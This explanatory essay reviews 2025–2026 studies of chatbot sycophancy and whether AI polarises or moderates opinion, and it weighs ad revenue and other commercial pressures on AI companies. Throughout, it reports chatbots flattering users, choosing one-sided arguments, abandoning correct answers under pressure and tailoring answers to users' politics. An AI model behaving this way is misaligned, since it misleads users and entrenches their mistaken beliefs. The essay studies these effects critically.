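These experiments can't show what would have happened if people hadn't talked to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This chatbot may have made people feel guiltier than they would have on their own, so part of the gap may come from criticism lowering their ratings. The researchers considered adding a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

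It is also unclear whether the agreeable chatbot gave worse advice in the live chats. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the real quarrels were deliberately ambiguous, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. Some of these people may have had nothing to apologise for, and the critical chatbot condemned them anyway.

The agreeable chatbot was at least realistic, since ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often when the researchers gave them the same conversations. The experiments therefore give a fair idea of how much people's judgments would change if a typical 2025 chatbot became harshly critical.

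### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their views on gun control and their certainty before and after the chat.

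The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and separated two ways a chatbot can be agreeable, by giving people facts that support their view or by simply telling them that their view makes sense.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The two chatbots therefore left people about 5 points apart in extremity, and nearly half of that gap came from the questioning chatbot. If the quarrel experiments worked the same way, much of their effect would have come from the critical chatbot, but nobody has tested this.

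The ordinary model did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. People seldom tell a chatbot to validate everything they say, so this result is closer to everyday use than the validating version's. The ordinary model may have agreed less, or it may have agreed but also given people some facts from the other side.

The third experiment supports the idea that facts matter most in changing beliefs. When both chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to the disagreeable one. When neither gave facts, the two groups' views did not differ detectably. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but a one-sided choice of facts changed beliefs. This fits the argument that people can believe what they want only when they can find reasons for it.

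In the invented city, then, a chatbot that calls the gloomy resident perceptive will please her, but one that tells her only about assaults is more likely to change her view. She may not notice the difference, because Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. After talking to the agreeable chatbots, people were also more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

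### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the behavior of people who used a chatbot with that of people who didn't. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each person ten tasks chosen at random from a set of 30. An earlier research team had compiled the set, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks to suit a particular result. In one task, people divided $3 between themselves and a stranger. In others, they invested money, estimated a tax bill, or judged a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Most tasks involved real payments.

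People read about a task and said which way they were leaning. In a third of cases, they then made their decision straight away. In another third, they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to resemble ChatGPT, using GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In the rest, they first talked with the same chatbot, but it had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

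The default chatbot favoured the side people already leaned towards. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that side, and 62 percent of the arguments in an average conversation supported it. The chatbot also agreed with people and flattered them in all 30 tasks.

To measure the effect on choices, Conlon and Schwardmann used the gap between the two camps in each task:

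polarization = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

In the task about sending money to a stranger, "up" means sending a substantial amount and "down" means sending little or nothing. Without a chatbot, the gap between the choices of people leaning up and people leaning down averaged 1.03 standard deviations across the tasks. The default chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.11 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.10, narrowing the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest exception was how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the chatbot seemed to widen the gap.

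The chatbot with the extra instruction favoured people's leanings more strongly, with 77 percent of its arguments on their side. It left the gap between the camps almost unchanged compared with no chatbot. The estimated narrowing was 0.03, and the data are compatible with anything from a narrowing of 0.10 to a widening of 0.04. Adding more sycophancy therefore removed the moderating effect of the conversation, but even this chatbot did not measurably widen the gap compared with no chatbot.

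Conlon and Schwardmann's main explanation for how a chatbot that argues mostly for one side can move people towards the other is that people have often overlooked the arguments against their own leaning. Suppose an investor who favours a risky fund has thought of four arguments for it and none against. The default chatbot gives her five arguments for the fund and three against. If the five include the four she already knew, she learns one new argument for the fund and three against it. A more sycophantic chatbot might give her seven for and two against, in which case she would learn three new arguments for the fund and two against it. These numbers are invented, but the shares match those in the experiment.

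Other results support this explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the default chatbot. The share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect better than agreement or flattery did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about facts. Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the result, because conversations of similar length had different effects depending on what the chatbot argued.

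But part of the headline figure may reflect random choices. Three tasks offered only two options, so if a conversation makes some people choose more randomly, the two camps will move closer together even if nobody learns anything. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with people's certainty about the best option, the average narrowing fell to 0.13, still clearly different from zero.

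### What the experts expected

Most researchers did not expect this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85 percent correctly predicted that the default chatbot would be sycophantic. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked them to assume this, 82 percent predicted that the chatbot would push people's choices further apart, and only 10 percent predicted a narrowing as large as the one that occurred. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers, as did economists and computer scientists.

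Some of the experts who predicted a narrowing did so for a different reason. They thought obvious flattery would backfire, so a more sycophantic chatbot would bring people closer together, but the opposite happened. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the default chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would counteract this.

The chatbots in the experiment might have been unusually balanced, so Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. They sent each one 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, and counted the arguments in its first reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 percent of the models were less sycophantic than the default chatbot in the experiment, and all of them were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy by this measure had shown no clear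 trend since 2024.

This makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of model. But the comparison covers only first replies to prepared messages about these 30 tasks. A model that is fairly balanced about investments may be much less balanced about its user's marriage. The models also had no memory of the user. In an earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues, a short memory profile made some models much more sycophantic.

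### Why the results differ

The findings look less contradictory next to the comparison behind each one.

| Study | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to side with the user | Chatbot told to side against the user | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate the user | Chat about pets | Attitudes became more extreme and more certain |
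| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary model | Chat about pets | No significant increase in extremity |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default chatbot | No chat | Choices moved closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to support the user's leaning | No chat | No clear change in the gap |

In studies that compared talking to an ordinary chatbot with having no relevant conversation, the chatbot did not make people more extreme on average. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that an agreeable adviser and a critical one leave people with very different views of a quarrel. But they did not compare either adviser with no advice, so the agreeable one may have changed people's views only a little.

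The amount of sycophancy matters too. Rathje and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann both found that a chatbot told to support the user entrenched people's views more than an ordinary one did. Ordinary chatbots might still be just as sycophantic on some subjects. They endorsed people's conduct in quarrels about as often as Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot did, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user.

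A chatbot can also teach a user less about a quarrel than about a factual subject. It can explain tax rates or investment risks to someone unfamiliar with them, but if a user has quarreled with her sister, it has only her account of what happened. If it also doesn't mention how the sister might see things, the user learns little except that an apparently neutral adviser is on her side. The confirming chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' rule-guessing experiment likewise gave people nothing that could correct their guesses.

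Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, so moral content alone doesn't explain the disagreement. But giving money to a stranger in an experiment is very different from deciding whether you have treated your sister badly. Their tasks rarely threatened anyone's self-image, and the researchers acknowledge that sycophancy might have stronger effects where people's identity is at stake.

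The studies also measured different outcomes. Certainty is especially easy to misread because it can rise when people learn something or when they hear praise, and researchers need another measure to tell which happened. Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot made people more certain of their decisions while moving them away from their initial leanings. In tasks with a correct answer, it also made them more accurate, so some of the extra certainty was justified. The more sycophantic version increased certainty further but seemed to improve accuracy less than the default did.

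The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to repeat the live quarrel experiment with an ordinary chatbot and add a comparison group that talks to no chatbot. Researchers could ask participants how right they felt before and after, and later ask the other person in the quarrel whether the participant ever apologized.

### What people prefer

The studies also seem to disagree about whether users like sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated agreeable answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than critical ones. They trusted the agreeable chatbot more, and in the live chats they were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged their beliefs.

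In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. When they could choose a chatbot for a later task, they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic one again, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers carried out these choices for a small random share of participants, so the choices had real consequences. The model people talked to mattered more than how sycophantic it was, and they were over 5 points more likely to want to keep GPT-5.2 than GPT-4o.

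Both patterns make sense if people like a moderate amount of agreement. Most would rather hear that they behaved reasonably than unacceptably, but they gain little when an adviser who already mostly agrees starts agreeing with everything. The subject may also matter. Someone who will earn a bonus for estimating a tax bill correctly has a reason to want accurate help, while someone describing a quarrel may mainly want support.

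Before each decision, participants could also say whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with the chatbot. They tended to want help with complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and were less interested in discussing moral ones. The chatbot did not polarize choices more in the tasks they wanted to discuss. But participants chose only among the experiment's tasks, so this result doesn't measure how often people turn to a chatbot after, for example, a fight with their partner.

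### Longer use and rare cases

All of these conversations were short. Conlon and Schwardmann's lasted at most four minutes, and Cheng and colleagues' live chats ended after eight rounds. The researchers measured the results immediately, so it's unclear whether the effects would fade by the next day or grow as someone returns to the same chatbot for months. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who already used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what regular use does to people, because regular users may differ from others in other ways.

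The experiments also controlled how people used the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann required participants to talk to it for at least two and a half minutes and offered a bonus for staying engaged and on topic. People at home may close the window after the first reassuring reply and miss the arguments against the view they lean toward. They may also repeat a question until they get the answer they want.

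Agreeable chatbots may affect people's relationships over time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks, for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Sycophantic chatbots gave people emotional support immediately, and over time people found human interaction harder and less rewarding. This could happen without any change in their factual beliefs. People may use a chatbot for much longer than three weeks, and Dana Calacci, who worked on Jain and colleagues' study of chatbot memory, told Penn State that the benefits and risks of extended conversations with like-minded models are still unknown.

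We can also learn almost nothing about rare disasters from average effects. The three projects by Cheng, Rathje, Conlon and their colleagues had about 7,200 participants in total. Suppose, as a made-up example, that chatbots caused delusions in one of every 10,000 users. There would be a roughly even chance that none of the participants was susceptible, and a single case would hardly change an average. Yet ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the same rate would mean delusions in 90,000 of them. A chatbot could therefore improve most people's decisions slightly and still do serious harm to many others.

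Short experiments would probably miss such cases even with far more participants. The 19 people whose delusions Mehta and colleagues studied had chat logs averaging more than 20,000 messages, while people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment exchanged about nine messages with the chatbot per task. Researchers can't ethically try to cause delusions, and Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes quarrels to avoid distressing people. Chat logs from people who were harmed can show how their conversations developed. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need logs from similar people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm.

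## Do chatbots pull people toward expert opinion instead?

Some writers expect chatbots to weaken catering, because people with very different politics can ask the same question and get much the same well-informed answer. The philosopher Dan Williams, who also developed the theory of a market for justifications, made this case in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, which builds on *Pro-social media* by the journalist Dylan Matthews. Some steps of their argument have much better support than others.

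Williams (2025) argued in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* that social media platforms mostly revealed popular beliefs that already existed. Editors and broadcasters had kept many of those beliefs out of view, and once anyone could publish, the people who held them could find each other and organise. Williams accepts that platforms reward sensational and one-sided posts, but he thinks critics overestimate how easily such posts manipulate the public and underestimate how many people want them. The feed experiments support him only in part. Reducing like-minded content on Facebook didn't change people's attitudes, but switching on X's ranked feed moved some users to the right.

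Chatbots draw more heavily on experts. A language model learns from a huge range of text, but its developer then trains it to narrow many plausible replies down to one that is safe and helpful. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* explains that this pushes answers toward the mainstream view. Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the reports, journals and newspapers they find. It takes effort to get a chatbot to cast doubt on climate change.

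Companies also have a commercial reason to make chatbots accurate. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams as saying that these companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone. Partisan or false answers would undermine that plan, and could also damage the companies' reputations and get them sued. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) gives the example of a law firm, which won't pay for inaccurate summaries of case law, however entertaining. But a social media company can make money from a false post that holds people's attention.

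Williams thinks chatbots may also be better than human experts at changing minds. They can respond to each person's doubts for as long as the person likes, without getting tired or rude. People hate to concede a point to someone who talks down to them, especially in front of others, but they can concede one to a chatbot in private without losing face.

Matthews explains why this should bring people's beliefs closer together. He compares chatbots to American network television in the mid-1960s, when 90 percent of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts. With so few channels, none gained much by being different, so all three gave viewers a similar picture of the world. A chatbot also behaves much the same for everybody until they tell it about themselves, unlike a feed, which shows each user something different.

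Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative". The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that he bases it mostly on his own extensive use of chatbots. He also expects the effect to be limited. Another Hvylya article cites his view that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in how people get information.

### How accurate and uniform the answers are

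Matthews's main example comes from X, where users can ask Grok to check a post. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, claimed she had tried to run people over. When users asked Grok about the video, it replied that she had not. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok or to Perplexity, another chatbot, in 2025. The two chatbots gave the same verdict in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a few. Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. However, this result comes from Grok's developer interface, not the version people use on X.

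A broader test in May 2026 gave worse results. The evaluation company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also said that 90 percent of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure combines very different faults.

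The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 35 percent of chatbot answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. The answers that looked most professional and best sourced were also the most likely to contain hidden errors. This weakens the commercial argument, because customers can reward accuracy only when they can recognise it. A law firm can look up a court case, but someone reading about a foreign election usually has no easy way to check the answer.

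The commentator Richard Hanania (2026) argues that most people choose a chatbot for its general usefulness and give little thought to its politics. He also thinks there is little demand for a chatbot that advertises itself as telling people what they want to hear, because people need to believe they are getting the truth. This second argument is weaker, because partisan newspapers and channels attract large audiences without advertising themselves that way.

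Whether a chatbot gives everyone the same answer depends on the subject. In Timoneda's tests, GPT's answers on abortion followed the user's views, but most systems' answers on climate change did not. Chatbots may therefore give people a shared view of settled facts and still cater to their views on questions of value.

### The Financial Times test

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tested the argument in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026). He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. According to Hvylya, each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users, which were language models playing people. Half had no stated politics, and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch used YouGov data on which chatbots Democrats and Republicans prefer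 to match simulated users to chatbots.

Every chatbot moved hardliners toward the centre on average, even when it knew the user's politics. Grok pulled people toward the centre-right, so it moved most users to the right but moderated the most conservative. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled people toward the centre-left by similar amounts. The chatbots almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, and such claims are more common on social media than among the public.

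The main weakness of this test is that nobody measured whether a person changed their mind. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final position with a fixed formula:

new position = 0.8 × user's first position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

For two users who start at u₁ and u₂ and get answers at c₁ and c₂, this means

new gap = 0.8 × (u₁ − u₂) + 0.2 × (c₁ − c₂)

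The gap between two users' views narrows whenever the chatbot's answers to them are closer together than their starting views were. Suppose two hardliners start at 0 and 10 on a political scale. If a chatbot gives them answers at 4 and 6, the gap shrinks from 10 to 8.4. If it caters to them heavily, with answers at 1 and 9, the gap still shrinks, to 9.6. A chatbot that copied each user's view exactly would leave the gap at 10. The formula therefore can't show people becoming more extreme after hearing their own view repeated, as people in Rathje and colleagues' experiment did after talking to a validating chatbot about gun control.

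Burn-Murdoch based the 20 percent weight on research about AI persuasion. Rosen-Birch objects that the chatbots in that research had instructions to persuade people, and that the research doesn't justify applying one figure to every conversation. He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That criticism is less fair, because half of the simulated users had political views that the chatbots could have flattered. The test does show that the chatbots' answers were usually more moderate than the views of committed partisans.

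*AI Pandering*, another study with simulated users, found that ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Both this and the earlier finding can be true, because a chatbot can move toward a user and still be much more moderate than she is. For example, the user might be at 10 while the chatbot moves from 4 to 6.

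Differences between chatbots also matter. Suppose two moderates both start at 5, and one gets an answer at 6 from Grok while the other gets one at 4 from GPT. Under Burn-Murdoch's formula, they end up at 5.2 and 4.8, so they no longer agree. Chatbots could bring hardliners closer together and still divide moderates, especially if Republicans and Democrats choose different systems.

### Evidence from real people

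The best-known evidence from real people is an experiment published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Hanania thinks this worked partly because the chatbot could respond to the specific evidence each person relied on, which few human fact-checkers have time to study.

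The researchers had told the chatbot to talk people out of their conspiracy theory. A believer using a chatbot at home doesn't give it that instruction, and may instead ask for evidence that supports the theory. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can correct false beliefs, but not that ordinary use will correct them. Vox reports that several other studies found a similar effect beyond conspiracy theories, on doubts about climate science and vaccine safety.

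Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, came closer to ordinary use by having people simply discuss policies with a chatbot. The 4,088 American participants considered proposals on 12 topics, including taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. Each talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About a quarter of the participants, the control group, talked about travel instead.

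Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in opinion with those in deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and puts questions to competing experts. Organisers ask participants for their opinions before and after. These polls show how opinion changes when people hear good arguments from several sides, though they don't reveal the correct policy.

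The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. This happened with both the political proposals and the proposals about chatbots, and there was no sign of it in the control group. About 44 percent of the people who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, even though Burn-Murdoch's test had placed Grok to the right of the others.

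But people's views did not move closer together. In the deliberative polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which could easily be chance. The overall spread of opinion also grew by about 0.1 points, but not significantly more than in the control group.

These results are consistent because average opinion can move without the gap between people changing. If one person goes from 2 to 3 and another from 8 to 9, the average rises by a point and they disagree as much as before. Expert information can therefore improve people's opinions without producing the shared beliefs that Matthews expects. Conlon and Schwardmann did find that ordinary chatbots narrowed the gap between people's choices, but their tasks included investing money and estimating a tax bill, where party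 loyalty matters less than it does for voting rules.

People in deliberative polls also talk to each other, which they don't do in private chats with a chatbot. A Republican who discusses taxes with a Democrat learns how a tax affects someone unlike him. If he talks to a chatbot, he asks about what already concerns him. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

Any effect on public opinion also depends on how many people ask chatbots about politics. In a survey of 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024, 9 percent had used chatbots for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54 percent who had used television and 36 percent who had used social media. The chatbot figure has probably risen since, because many more people now use chatbots. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that even with widespread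 AI use, most people will still follow little political news and their opinions will be hard to change for long. People who never look for news about Congress may never ask a chatbot about it either.

### When the experts are wrong

If chatbots do pull people toward expert opinion, this helps only to the extent that the experts are right. Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to the public. Hvylya reports that Williams sees the same weakness in both, which is that expert opinion is often biased or mistaken, and relying on it could leave fewer views in circulation.

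Network television had this problem. In 1961 CBS fired the newsman Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in the South. Matthews notes that a few years later Smith could say the same things without trouble, because the mood of the country had changed. The picture of the world that viewers shared in 1961 left out a view that many of them later accepted.

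A shared source also leads people to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose a town has ten newspapers, each gets one story in ten wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On any given story, about one reader in ten will be misinformed, and the others can argue with them. If everyone instead asks a single chatbot that gets one story in ten wrong, people will be wrong just as often, but all on the same stories, so nobody will have a reason to object.

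Moderate opinion is also different from expert opinion. Suppose half of the invented city thinks burglary rose by 20 percent and the other half thinks it didn't change. The middle position is a rise of 10 percent, but the police recorded a fall of 12 percent. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, gives climate change as a real example. Newspapers and broadcasters that gave sceptics equal time for balance moved their coverage away from what scientists thought.

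The same post's author discussed the data with Burn-Murdoch and concluded that the survey questions had been chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans, so the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, a move toward Burn-Murdoch's "centre" is a move toward the midpoint between the two American parties. On many of the 61 topics, there may be no expert consensus for chatbots to move people toward.

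A company can also change what its chatbot treats as mainstream. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, warns that if one or a few companies controlled the models everyone uses, they could filter what people learn just by choosing which of a model's biases to correct. Hanania doubts that an owner can push this very far. When Musk tried to make Grok "anti-woke", it began to imitate Nazi accounts, and he had to back down. But small changes may be easier. Timoneda tested two versions of Grok in 2026, and the answers to liberals about abortion moved well to the right between them. Each answer would have looked normal to the person who got it.

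### Four media compared

Chatbots share some features with each of the older media:

| | Newspaper | Television channel | Social media feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the content | Editors | Producers and presenters | Ranking software, using the user's clicks and follows | The model, guided by the user's question |
| How finely the content is divided | One edition for all readers | One broadcast for a city or country | A different mix of posts for each user | A different answer for each question, and sometimes for each user |
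| Whether others can see it | Yes | Yes | Most single posts, but not the whole feed | Usually not |
| Whether the audience can question it | Slowly, by letter or through a rival paper | Hardly at all | Users can reply to posts, but not to the ranking | Yes, immediately |
| What brings in money | Subscriptions and advertising | Advertising and fees from cable companies | Advertising, which depends on attention | Mostly subscriptions and business use, with some advertising |

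The chatbot is the only medium that can answer a follow-up question straight away, which is the main reason to hope it will correct people. It is also the hardest for anyone else to check. Grok's replies on X are an exception, because everyone in the discussion can read them. Matthews's main example and the study of 1.6 million fact-checks both come from that public setting, so they may be weak evidence about private chats, where nobody from the other side is there to complain about a slanted answer.

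### Answers nobody else can see

When a newspaper leaves out the burglary figure, a rival can print it, the police chief can demand a correction, and a reader who buys both papers can put the facts together. Gentzkow and Shapiro could measure newspapers' slant because anyone could search what the papers had printed, and Dominion could sue Fox News because millions of people had seen the broadcasts. This scrutiny benefits even people who never read a newspaper, because editors know that others check what they print.

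If a chatbot gives the gloomy resident only the assault figure, none of this happens. The police chief doesn't know that anybody needs correcting. A rival company can't offer the resident the missing fact, because it doesn't know what she asked or what she was told. If the chatbot makes the same omission for 10,000 other people, each sees one reasonable-looking answer, and nobody outside the company that runs the chatbot can see the pattern.

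A feed is private too, but other people can find and answer most of the posts in it. If a false post about the police spreads through thousands of feeds, someone will probably reply to it. Researchers have also used browser extensions to record and rearrange people's feeds. A chatbot's answer has no public copy, so researchers can study it only if the user or the company shares it.

The resident can ask the chatbot what it left out, but she first has to suspect something is missing. People tend to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so those who most need to ask may be the least likely to.

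Making every conversation public would solve this problem but create worse ones, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their doubts. Privacy may also make chatbots more persuasive, since it lets people give up a belief, such as a conspiracy theory, without embarrassment. But it would also hide a chatbot that was encouraging someone to keep that belief.

Outsiders therefore rely mostly on audits with invented users, such as Timoneda's. Chara Podimata of MIT, who worked on a study of 16 million chatbot responses about an election, told Fortune (2025) that researchers should repeat such work for every US election, partly to learn how models adjust their answers to different users. One audit isn't enough, because companies keep changing their models. Invented users also lack the months of past conversations that a chatbot may remember with a real person, so an audit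 can miss the answers that depend most on the user.

Companies could design their chatbots to make this checking easier. Podimata's colleague Sarah Cen suggested to Fortune that a chatbot could start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the user's follow-up questions shape the rest. The resident and her neighbour would then both start with the same crime figures, and a journalist or the police chief could see that first answer by asking the same question.

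## Will commercial and political pressure make AI cater more?

A company that gave everyone the same first answer, as Cen suggests, would risk losing users to a chatbot that agreed with them. A chatbot can agree with everyone, whereas a newspaper that pleases some readers annoys others. Whether companies allow this depends largely on what earns them money and what gets them into trouble.

### What earns the money

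In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT safer, partly by removing some sycophantic language. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that executives then worried the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and aimed to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for "better use of user signals". User feedback had probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that spring.

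A year later, OpenAI changed its main target. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo of 3 December 2026 in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue before weekly users and to plan about six months ahead instead of two years.

This could weaken or strengthen the pressure to cater to users. People who chat for hours without paying now matter less to the business, and companies that pay for accurate work matter more. But agreement pleases users at once, while a loss of trust may take years to reduce sales. A six-month horizon also makes it harder for OpenAI to keep its promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

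Like social media feeds, ChatGPT now carries ads. OpenAI began testing them in February 2026, for Americans on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. By the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. UDN's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算* explains that the higher figure scales up the sales of that one day, so $2 billion, about 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue, is the better guide.

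$2 billion a year spread over 1.2 billion weekly users is about $1.70 per person. The cheapest paid plan in the US costs $96 a year. So OpenAI currently earns little from the ads it can show during an extra hour of a free user's time. That may change. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that in April the company told investors to expect $100 billion a year from ads by the end of the decade. If the number of users stayed the same, that would be about $83 per person.

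OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and rules out ads near political topics during the ad test. A conversation about crime policy therefore earns no advertising money directly, but it may do so indirectly by bringing the user back to ask about something advertisers sell, such as running shoes.

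The same document puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In December, Brockman called revenue the company's most important business metric, though Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that he also told staff to resist commercial pressures that interfere with the company's mission. Outsiders can't easily tell which commitment takes priority when the two conflict. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* therefore proposes independent audits and strictly separating the staff who optimise ads from those who shape the model's behaviour.

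A chatbot company that sells no ads still has an incentive to please its users. Anthropic has kept ads out of Claude, but it sells subscriptions, which people renew only if they like the product. Altman told CMSWire that people like a chatbot to get to know them and be supportive. According to the article, memory could also keep them from switching to a competitor. A company whose users find it hard to leave can contradict them more often with less risk of losing them, but it can also push its own views, much as Sinclair changed its stations' news without losing many viewers.

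### What users reward

People mention truthfulness more than almost anything else they want from AI. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people reward it. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its instructions. The default version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic.

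In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. In a separate study, 200 Americans each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated that version on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with the accurate version | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version |
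|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accurate version least and trusted it less than the default, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. A company that cared only about ratings would therefore have a reason to avoid making its chatbot less agreeable, but little reason to make it more agreeable. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people preferred agreement to criticism (Cheng and colleagues) but gained nothing from extra sycophancy (Conlon and Schwardmann).

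The ratings don't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a different test. Their instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have rated the accurate version lower because it was blunt. If so, companies could fix much of the problem by training models to disagree more kindly.

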